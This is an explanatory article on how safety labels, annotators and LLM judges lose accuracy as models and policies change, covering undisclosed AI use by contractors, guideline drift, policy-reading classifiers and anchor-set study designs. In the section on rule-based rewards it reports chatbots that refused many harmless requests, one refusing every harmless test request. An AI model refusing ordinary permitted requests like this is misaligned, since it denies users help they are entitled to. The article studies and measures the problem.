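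Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports for 404 Media on the use of AI by contractors who worked on OpenAI's models, some of whom rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. One said that reviewers constantly caught people using AI, and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it bans the use of language models and removes anyone it catches.

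The report does not count the affected labels or show that contractors used AI on safety evaluations in particular, but it does show how hard enforcement is. Under internal instructions, reviewers were not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, or to tell contractors what had aroused suspicion. They looked instead for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. A written critique can contain such clues, but a bare label of "safe" has no wording or punctuation to check, and a contractor can hide how quickly they chose it by waiting before submitting it.

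HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises interviews that AI trainers gave to *New Scientist*. One worker said that only careless people get caught using AI, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another started using AI to check her work against the guidelines, because she was afraid of losing her income over a mistake, and gradually came to use it for everything. Her case suggests that workers do not always use AI out of laziness, and that early use may even reduce errors.

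Undisclosed copying has the same effects as in the model above, but the team does not know to correct for them. Annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, so a team that rewards agreement will reward copying. Careless labelling is easier to notice. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they picked replies at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Random choices lower agreement, so ordinary quality checks may catch them.

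*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether workers agree honestly or because they copied from a language model. The method collects a model's answers to the same items, then scores workers on how closely their answers are related to each other beyond what the model's answers would explain.

For example, suppose a chatbot calls 100 outputs safe, and two annotators each flag 15 of them as unsafe. If their flags were unrelated, they would share about two on average. If they share ten, they have probably both noticed something the chatbot missed. Two annotators who copied the chatbot would flag none of the 100, so their perfect agreement would not count in their favor.

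The method works best if the team can guess which model its annotators consult, because different chatbots give different answers. It also has trouble with annotators who read an output properly and then submit the chatbot's answer anyway. The paper concludes that catching every such strategy may require checking many labels against known correct answers, which safety teams often do not have.

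## How do written guidelines affect how long safety labels stay valid?

Safety labels that a team knows to be correct may not stay correct. Developers set policies on what their models may produce, and written guidelines turn these policies into instructions for annotators. If a developer decides that its chatbot may give frank advice about safer drug use, a response that annotators rightly labeled unsafe last year should now be labeled safe, even though neither the response nor the annotators have changed.

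### Setting a standard or surveying opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines from descriptive ones. Annotators following prescriptive guidelines all apply one standard, whether or not they share it, while those following descriptive guidelines give their personal views. A company enforcing its own content policy needs prescriptive labels, but a researcher studying whom a chatbot offends needs descriptive ones.

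Röttger and colleagues compared the two by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guideline made annotators agree more about which posts were hateful. In the Myanmar project described earlier, agreement rose mainly because annotators almost stopped using the "hate speech" label. Here, the figures in the table imply that the less common label still made up about 17% of labels in the group with the detailed guideline, compared with about 20% in the other two groups.

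People who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal views, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. A team that gives its annotators a one-sentence definition of harm may therefore believe they are applying a standard when they are giving their own opinions.

Prescriptive labels, which apply a written policy, are more consistent than descriptive ones, but they become outdated when the policy changes. Descriptive labels record what particular people thought at a particular time, so they become outdated when opinions shift, or when the team wants to know about a population that its annotators don't represent. This is harder to notice than a policy change because shifts in public opinion usually have no clear date. Representing a population is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues cite one study that collected views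 from 641 people, but on only 15 posts.

When annotators disagree under a prescriptive guideline, either someone misapplied it or it is unclear, and both problems can be fixed. Under a descriptive guideline, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and agreement statistics cannot distinguish the two. Many datasets were labeled under guidelines that are not clearly of either kind, which makes it hard to know what would put their labels out of date.

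### What outdated labels did to a chatbot

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) write in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that safety labels can become outdated as guidelines change to keep up with more capable models and new user behaviour. Correcting the labels often means relabelling or collecting new data, which they call "expensive and time consuming". Vague instructions lead to the same expense. For example, some of their annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

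Mu and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward model built partly on outdated safety labels, and the chatbot refused too many harmless requests. When they added a reward based on written rules, needless refusals fell by about 10 percentage points, and F1, which here balances avoiding unsafe answers against avoiding needless refusals, rose from 87.7 to 94.2. The share of refusals written in the style that the current policy required rose from 0% to 75%.

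The method breaks the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Separate rules specify which combinations are desirable for each type of request, and the researchers fit a weight to each feature so that better answers earn higher rewards:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

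Each φ is usually the probability that one statement is true, and each w is its weight.

Labels that record whether a statement about an answer is true can stay valid after a policy changes. If the developer decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, a label marking an answer as containing one is still correct, whereas a score of 7 out of 7 for a "perfect refusal" becomes wrong for every answer that contains an apology. With the statement labels, only the rule has to change, and refitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. But if the new policy depends on something the statements don't cover, the team needs a new statement and new labels to test it.

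The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to develop the method. For comparison, experienced annotators rated four answers to each of about 5,900 training prompts, or some 23,500 answers in all. Comparing answer counts overstates the saving in human judgements, because each of the 518 answers needed a verdict on many statements.

It is also unclear how much of the needless refusal came from the age of the labels. Mu and colleagues call the old data outdated but do not explain what had changed in the policy. A chatbot of the same size trained on fresh human labels had an F1 of 85.7, slightly worse than the one trained on old labels. An earlier version of the chatbot trained on fresh labels had refused every harmless request in the test. The annotators had followed their instructions, but the instructions did not specify how often to include a needless refusal among the answers they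 rated. As a result, the reward model was trained on too few needless refusals with low scores. A team whose chatbot refuses too much should check for gaps like this before blaming old labels.

The chatbot trained with rules was also somewhat less safe than the one trained on fresh human labels. When experienced researchers judged the largest versions, 97.3% of its answers were free of unsafe content, compared with 100% for the one trained on human labels. But it answered 97.0% of harmless requests, compared with 84.7%. The method also needs a capable model to check the statements. The largest model was right 94% of the time on average, but the next largest only 75%.

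### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer can also give a classifier the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier infers the difference between safe and unsafe content from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy, so a new policy requires retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive the policy with the text to be judged and reason about how the policy applies to it, so a developer can change the policy by editing a document.

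Old labels are still a problem when testing such a classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes results on moderation labels from 2022. OpenAI used its current policies for the test but had to adapt one that had changed since 2022. Otherwise, a classifier that correctly followed the current policy would have lost marks for doing so.

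In an internal test, the larger model labelled a text correctly under all of several policies 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. Because a single error counts as a failure, a model that was 86% accurate on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only about 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It also warns that the models' written reasoning may not reflect the policy they were asked to apply, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that a model followed the policy.

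Independent tests have found that many language models don't fully follow the policies they read. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Their annotators recorded each prompt's topic and severity, and a rule used these to label the prompt safe or unsafe. The researchers could therefore work out the correct labels under a new policy without further annotation.

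One altered policy made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even in neutral information. On a multilingual set of prompts, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%. Under the original policy, the judges were as accurate without the policy text as with it.

Most of the judges could follow instructions unrelated to safety, correctly applying a policy that banned only mentions of ball sports. They changed their verdicts under the altered policies more than twice as often when Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort prompts into categories "1" and "2" without mentioning safety. This suggests that training had given them a fixed idea of what "unsafe" means. Using the neutral categories improved accuracy in most comparisons, but it is not a dependable remedy,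 because in one comparison it lowered accuracy from 68% to 49%.

These results are mostly averages, so they don't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard adapted. Judges varied a good deal, with GPT-5.2 among the most adaptable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive. When they replaced a strict policy on the behaviour of AI agents with a lenient one, five judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The judges probably changed their verdicts more easily because the policies covered the same risks and differed only in how much risk they tolerated, and because the sample contained many borderline cases. Weng and colleagues measured the direction of the changes but not whether the right verdicts had changed.

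Weng and colleagues found that the judges sometimes changed their verdicts when the policy was reworded but its meaning stayed the same. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite preserved the meaning. The researchers compared how many verdicts changed after a rewrite with how many changed when a judge read the same text again. For one judge, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 9.1% of verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge they tested, showed no such effect overall. For an evaluation team using a weaker judge, rewording the policy could by itself change the measured unsafe rate.

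Training a model specifically for safety doesn't guarantee that it will follow a new policy. *LPG* (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so the correct label became "safe". The specialised classifier DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for a small general model and 82% for a version of that model that reasoned first.

Newer specialised models may be closing this gap. *AdaGuard* (2026) achieved an F1 of 88.2 on policies supplied at the time of judgement, almost matching the 88.8 of a much larger general model. An unrelated classifier, also named *AdaGuard* (2026), judges agents' behaviour under rules that users write, and was 89.3% accurate on one benchmark but only 71.8% on another. Such results are still uncommon because, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out, developers usually build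 and test safety classifiers under a single fixed policy.

### Rules that do not fit new outputs

Neither a classifier nor a person can apply a rule that the policy lacks, even if they read the policy perfectly. Many safety guidelines date from a time when a chatbot either refused a harmful request or carried it out. For example, under one rule in the *CourtGuard* (2026) evaluation, a response is unsafe if the prompt is harmful and the response indicates compliance. Anything the rules don't catch is considered safe.

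Suppose 100 users ask how to get into an ex-partner's email account. An older model refuses 80 times and gives full instructions 20 times, so everyone who applies the rule finds an unsafe rate of 20%. A newer model refuses 50 times and gives full instructions 5 times. In the other 45 answers, it declines to help with the break-in but explains how attackers usually get into accounts, "so that you can protect your own". The explanation is ordinary security advice in 36 of these answers and detailed enough to use against the ex-partner in the other nine.

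| What annotators count as compliance | Older model, unsafe | Newer model, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Only full instructions | 20% | 5% |
| Any help with the subject | 20% | 50% |
| Help that someone could use to break in | 20% | 14% |

An annotator who counts only full instructions as compliance and one who counts any help would agree on all of the older model's answers but only 55 of the newer model's. They would disagree because the word "compliance", which was clear enough for the older answers, is too vague for the newer ones, not because either annotator has become less careful. The newer model looks four times safer than the older one if only full instructions count, but two and a half times more dangerous if any help counts.

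Splitting a safety judgment into separate questions helps. Mu and colleagues check separately whether an answer complies fully, whether it complies in part, and whether it contains disallowed content. Partial compliance cannot have one fixed label because, under their rules, the ideal answer to a user who seems at risk of self-harm responds to part of the message but declines to provide methods. Even with the questions separated, their largest model was least accurate at judging whether an answer fully complied, getting it right 83% of the time.

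A user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions over several turns, so that each reply is acceptable on its own but the replies together are harmful. Annotators told to judge only the last reply will miss this harm. If the guideline tells them to judge the whole conversation, they may blame the model for what the user wrote.

OpenAI replaced an older set of test prompts with one that contains many longer conversations, because its recent models scored almost perfectly on the old set. On requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, its open model gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time on the old set and 69% on the new one. The longer conversations explain only part of this difference, because OpenAI also made the new set harder in other ways. The labels on the old prompts could all still be correct, but the prompts no longer show which recent model is safer.

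When labelling records of agents' behaviour, annotators need to know whether to judge each step or the whole record, whether a harmful action counts if it fails, and how much risk is acceptable. Weng and colleagues drew on ASSEBench, a benchmark that includes 1,476 such records, each with one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. The two labels differ for about 10% of the records, so a guideline that doesn't specify how strict to be leaves about that share of labels to the annotator's judgment.

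Reasoning traces also make it unclear what annotators should judge. A model may plan something harmful in its trace and then refuse, or conclude that it should refuse and then help, as in the example from Chan and colleagues. A guideline written for final answers doesn't cover how to label the whole output in either case. In *Chain of Risk*, annotators avoided this problem by scoring the trace and the answer separately.

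### Standards that change during the work

Even a careful guideline may change once people start using it. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs users had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

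A change in an annotator's standards can distort a comparison between models. Suppose an annotator labels 500 outputs from an older model and then 500 from a newer one. In each set, 5% are plainly unsafe and 10% are partly helpful answers of the kind described above. The annotator accepts the partly helpful answers in the first set but labels them unsafe in the second. The measured unsafe rate rises from 5% to 15%, although the models are equally safe. If the annotator had read the outputs in random order and changed standards halfway through, both rates would have been about 10%. The comparison would then be fair, but neither rate would reflect a single standard.

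The users in this study designed their own checks and could revise them freely. Hired annotators usually have to follow someone else's guideline, so their official criteria may be more stable. But the people who write that guideline also learn from outputs. Mu and colleagues found that to collect good human labels, a team has to audit weekly for gaps in the instructions and then update the annotators. For example, they had asked for a diverse set of answers to each prompt and later had to explain what "diverse" meant. Unless a team relabels earlier items after each update, its dataset mixes labels made under different instructions.

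Revising criteria is often an improvement because the new standard may cover a harm that the old one missed. A team that forbids revisions will keep its labels consistent but may continue to miss that harm. It can avoid choosing between consistency and coverage by recording which version of the guideline produced each label and relabelling an anchor set under every new version.

Annotators can help find gaps in a guideline if they have somewhere to describe them. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for harm and choose reasons from categories such as bias, violence and sexual content. People also left 5,372 optional comments, many about problems the categories left out, such as distorted faces or a picture that didn't fit its prompt. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most, and images rated as not harmful drew the second-largest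 number of mentions of fear. Not every frightening picture is unsafe, and a third of the annotators left no comments. Still, a comment box is an easy way to find gaps before agreement among annotators falls.

### Working out which rule an annotator follows

Annotators who read the same guideline may apply different rules, and they may not be able to explain accurately which rules they use. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer each annotator's rule from the labels alone. They compile a list of features that might matter, such as "mentions a weapon" or "the model asks a follow-up question", and a language model marks which of these each conversation contains. The researchers then fit a simple rule to each annotator's labels. The rule classifies a conversation as unsafe if it contains any of several combinations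 of features.

They applied this to the chatbot conversations in DICES and compared each rater's inferred rule with one fitted to experts' labels. Three differences stood out:

- Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the model had replied safely. Their task was to judge only the model.
- Some objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
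- Some objected when the model asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue.

The experts labeled all of these replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues think annotators who judged the user's words failed to follow the instructions, and that clearer instructions should fix this. They trace the other two to gaps in the policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject or asking a question was good enough. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the model replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

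This is more useful than an agreement score because it suggests what to change in the guideline. But the inferred rules are only approximate. When Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as annotators, the rules predicted 71–83% of the models' labels but identified only 47–78% of the outputs the models had called unsafe. In a simpler test, the researchers told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed the difference.

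A team also cannot tell from labels alone why an annotator follows a rule. An annotator who seems to have misread the instructions may have understood them and still felt that a friendly reply to a racist remark was wrong. This matters especially in DICES because the dataset was meant to capture differences of opinion. A team could ask the annotators whether the inferred rule describes what they were doing, which would take much less time than having them explain every label.

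The method could also help track how annotators' rules change over time. If a team inferred each annotator's rule for successive models, it might find that someone who used to judge only the model's reply had begun to judge the user as well. The comparison would work only if the list of features covered what was new in the later outputs.

### Google's instruction not to skip

Guidelines also determine which outputs annotators may decline to judge. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a change in the instructions for contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated Google's Gemini chatbot. The article was based on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. Previously, the contractors could skip a prompt if they lacked essential expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance told them not to skip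 prompts that required specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent.

One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping had been to pass a prompt to someone better able to judge it. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, and that the ratings are useful in aggregate. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood.

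Google's reply is reasonable for formatting, because someone with no medical training can tell whether a medical answer is well organised. The old rule would also leave specialist subjects underrepresented in the ratings if nobody with the right expertise picked up the skipped prompts. But a partial rating may later be mistaken for a judgement of the whole answer. Suppose 20 of 200 medical answers contain a dangerous error and the raters notice six. If the team ignores the raters' notes, it will report an error rate of 3% instead of 10%. Under the old rule, those answers might have had no rating, and the gap would have been obvious.

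Such a change also makes earlier and later ratings hard to compare. If a rater reported no accuracy problem before the change, it usually meant that someone who felt qualified had found nothing wrong, but afterwards it might mean only that the rater couldn't tell. No later public report appears to show whether Google kept the instruction or measured its effect.

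## How can a study tell whether its annotators have fallen behind?

A single agreement figure for each model cannot show why agreement changed. Suppose annotators agree on 79% of labels for one model's outputs and on 62% for its successor's. The newer outputs may be harder to judge, the annotators may have become less careful, or a revised guideline may have left more cases open. The share of unsafe outputs may also have changed, which can raise or lower any agreement statistic even if the annotators are as good as before.

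Steady agreement doesn't show that accuracy has held up either, because annotators can miss the same errors. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. Each DICES conversation has over a hundred safety ratings, yet *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief from rater error.

### Crossing outputs with labelling rounds

A better design measures accuracy and varies the outputs and the labelling rounds separately. In the first round, annotators label outputs from the old model. When the new model arrives, they label those outputs again, mixed with outputs from the new model. The old outputs are an anchor set, a fixed set that annotators relabel at intervals. The team scores every label against reference labels obtained independently of the annotators.

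Here are invented results with 400 outputs in each cell:

| Share of labels that are correct | Old model's outputs | New model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 88% | Impossible, as they did not exist |
| Second round | 86% | 74% |

On the old outputs, accuracy fell by 2 points between rounds. The 95% margin for a difference between two proportions is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

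which gives about 4.7 points here, so there is no clear sign of annotator drift. Within the second round, accuracy was 12 points lower on the new outputs than on the old ones, with a margin of about 5.5. The new outputs are therefore harder for these annotators to judge. A team that compared only the 88% with the 74% would see a fall of 14 points without knowing that most of it came from the outputs.

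If the second round had instead produced 75% on the old outputs and 74% on the new ones, the explanation would be a change in the annotators or their guideline. The new outputs would be about as easy to judge as the old ones.

The absence of clear drift does not prove that there was none. The interval around the 2-point fall runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 7. Pairing the anchor items can narrow it. If *b* labels changed from right to wrong between rounds and *c* changed from wrong to right, the margin is

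1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With *b* = 28 and *c* = 20, the fall is still 2 points but the margin shrinks to 3.4. Pairing helps because annotators tend to mislabel the same outputs in both rounds. If the mistakes in the two rounds were unrelated, about 91 labels would change and the margin would return to 4.7. That could happen with an anchor set of contested outputs, on which people repeat their own labels only about 75% of the time. To reduce the margin to 2 points, a team would need about 1,150 paired anchor items if 12% of labels change, or about 2,200 items in each round without pairing.

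### What the team has to hold constant

Because of the empty cell, the design can't show how the annotators would have done on the new outputs a year earlier. They may have learned a good deal between rounds, in which case 74% could be an improvement. A partial substitute is to recruit people with little experience of newer models, train them as the team trained the original annotators, and give them the new outputs.

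Overall accuracy also depends on the share of unsafe outputs. Annotators who catch 60% of unsafe outputs and correctly pass 95% of safe ones are 91.5% accurate when 10% of outputs are unsafe, but 77.5% accurate when half are. The old and new sets should therefore contain the same share of unsafe outputs, and the team should report the missed-error rate separately. Measuring that rate precisely takes more unsafe outputs than most random samples contain. With 40 unsafe outputs in each cell, a 20-point rise in the missed-error rate, from 30% to 50%, has a margin of error of 21 points. With 200, the margin is about 9 points.

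The order in which annotators label the outputs also matters. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If annotators labelled all the old outputs before the new ones, tiredness could produce a gap as large as the 12 points in the example. Mixing the old and new outputs in random order prevents this.

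The margins above reflect only the choice of outputs. If four people supplied all the labels, a different four might have produced quite different results. Using the same people in both rounds ensures that a difference between rounds isn't due to a change of annotators, but only a larger group can show whether the result applies to other annotators.

### A real study with an anchor item

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used an anchor, an item rated twice, to check whether people's standards had moved. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from their own field. In a second round, typically about three weeks later, they rated another AI-selected set of six and the same human-written idea. Nobody had told them that an idea would return.

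The anchor's average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The interval includes zero, so the average researcher may not have become more generous at all, and the title's claim that judgement drifts is stronger than this result supports. Individual scores were much less stable. By the study's estimate, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change of view.

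Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI system to the first set of ratings. Its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they corrected for the change in the anchor's scores. Without a similar correction, a safety team could credit a new model with an improvement that came from more lenient annotators. But subtracting an uncertain shift also makes the result less certain, so the correction could hide a real gain. One anchor item per person is too few, and people's standards for a human-written idea may change differently from their standards for AI-generated ones.

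Anchor sets also become less reliable over time. Annotators may remember the items, a new guideline may change the right answers, and old outputs gradually stop resembling those of current models. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human-labelled anchors to tell whether a change in scores comes from an LLM judge or from the system it scores. It warns that if the standard behind the human labels shifts, this interpretation is weaker until someone refreshes the anchors. A team could replace a quarter of the set each round, so that consecutive rounds share 300 of 400 items.

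### Reference labels when annotators may be wrong

The design fails if the reference labels come from the same kind of people whose accuracy is in question. One alternative is to plant errors. For example, an editor can change a single dosage in an answer that experts have checked, so any annotator who approves the edited answer has missed an error. The editor can also control how subtle the error is.

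However, a new model may make errors that nobody has thought of, and editors cannot plant those. Simple checks are especially weak. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed its official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Some of those falls may be due to chance, because the researchers selected these nine people because their accuracy had dropped.

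Specially constructed items can also misrepresent the size of a change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions of LLM judges that score research proposals. On an anchor set that included deliberately chosen clean and flawed proposals, Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations. On 220 other proposals, the difference was only 0.11 and could have been zero. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the anchor set instead understated the shift, at 0.45 compared with 0.73 in the wider pool. The study tested LLM judges, but human annotators could also react differently to constructed items.

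Planted edits are more informative if some of them should leave the verdict unchanged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested seven LLM judges with small edits, some of which altered what the judge was supposed to assess and others only the style. It also found that simple models that saw only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge, or an annotator, can therefore match many human labels by responding to style. The method still depends on human annotators, who decided which way each edit should move the verdict. But comparing two versions that differ in one place is much easier than finding an error in a long answer.

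Reference labels can also come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. These labels are inexpensive and don't depend on anyone's impression of the output, but they seldom cover harm, and an annotator who is good at spotting wrong proofs may still be poor at spotting manipulative advice. Checking only the final answer also gives full marks to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance.

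The third option is a longer review by experts with access to sources and, for agents, logs of the model's actions. This suits safety questions best, but it is expensive, and the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues show that experts may apply different standards. Experts can also find new outputs harder to judge. Suppose an annotator is always 88% accurate on yes-or-no labels, and the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's. The annotator would score 84% against experts who are right 95% of the time on old outputs, but 77% if those experts are right only 85% of the time on new ones. The annotator would seem to have fallen behind even though only the experts had become less accurate. If experts and annotators overlook the same errors, a real decline in the annotators' accuracy stays hidden. A team could roughly check the experts too by planting some errors in the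 outputs they review.

### How many people should label each output?

A team with a fixed budget can have a few people label many outputs or many people label a few. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied this choice with a simulator that imitates the ratings in real datasets. The simulator generates answers from two models, one made worse by a set amount, and checks whether a given number of items and raters per item would reveal the difference at p < 0.05. The total budget ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings.

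They used five datasets, two of which contain different questions about the same tweets. The table gives the smallest budget that worked for each dataset and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. "Accuracy" means how often a model matches the raters' most common answer. "Spread of opinion" compares the full range of answers. For example, if 60% of raters call a comment toxic and the model predicts 90%, the distance is 0.3.

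| Dataset | Accuracy | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| JobsQ1 (tweets, 5 possible answers) | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
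| JobsQ3 (tweets, 12 possible answers) | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. A small group of raters can easily miss the majority view on a contested item. If 60% of all possible raters would call an output unsafe, most raters in a group of three will call it safe 35% of the time. This falls only to 32% with five raters and 21% with 15.

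Yet one or two raters per item worked best for accuracy on four of the five datasets. A team can find out which model matches people more often without every label being right, because noise in individual labels averages out over many items. The advice to use more than ten raters applies mainly when the team wants to measure the spread of opinion.

Earlier studies also differ on how many ratings to collect per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible within a fixed budget.

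The largest numbers of raters per item in the table would be a poor choice for a safety evaluation because they leave too few outputs to cover every kind of failure a new model might have. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item, only about eight comments get rated, and the last row implies a comparison based on a single tweet. The researchers also have not checked the simulation against newly collected ratings, which they say they could not afford.

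For the crossed design, which scores annotators against reference labels, it is usually better to label more outputs than to label each one several times. With 1,200 labels per cell, labelling 1,200 outputs once reduces the margin of error on the 12-point gap from 5.5 to about 3.2. Labelling 400 outputs three times each makes sense if the team wants to know how accurate the majority vote is.

### Judges validated on old outputs

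Many teams check an LLM judge against human labels once and then use it on one model after another. Suppose the check shows that the judge catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On an old model with a true unsafe rate of 20%, it flags 22% of outputs. A new model has the same unsafe rate, but its unsafe outputs are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge now flags 16% of outputs, so the new model wrongly appears safer than the old one.

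Correcting for the judge's known errors does not solve this if the error rates are out of date. The usual correction is

true unsafe rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

where *m* is the share flagged, *s* the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. With the old rates, the estimate for the new model is 0.11 / 0.85, or 13%, instead of 20%. A hundred new outputs that people have reliably identified as unsafe would be enough to expose the problem, since a catch rate of 60% on that sample has a margin of about 10 points.

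LLM judges can be tested in all four cells of the crossed design, because an old judge can be kept unchanged and run on new outputs. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to choose the correct one of two answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On the mathematics problems, every judge trained on answers from weaker, mostly older models was less accurate on answers from stronger, newer ones. Retraining on newer answers helped, so those answers were not impossible to judge. Judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones. These results apply most directly to specially trained judges, because a general model prompted to act as a judge has not learned from one generation's answers in the same way.

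*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) retested four specialised safety judges on 6,642 human-labelled outputs that four open models had produced under five kinds of attack. In samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model they were judging. The HarmBench benchmark's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

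These figures exaggerate how often the judges fail in ordinary use. Another automated judge had already classed every output in the study as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. If a judge gets 900 plain refusals right and is 55% accurate on 100 difficult outputs, its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but how dangerous a model appears depends on the difficult outputs. Human annotators also labelled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so a judge with a stricter definition of harm would score lower. All four judges are much weaker than the best general models of late 2026.

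### The Alternative Annotator Test

Before relying on a judge, a team needs to decide how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual annotators, who don't match the majority perfectly either. For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the test works like this:

1. At least three annotators label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the LLM labels the same items.
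2. The team sets one annotator aside. For each item, it calculates how many of the remaining annotators agree with the LLM and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. It calculates L, the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as that person, and H, the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. It tests whether L is greater than H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
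5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The test in step 4 uses the statistic

t = (H − L − ε) / (s / √n)

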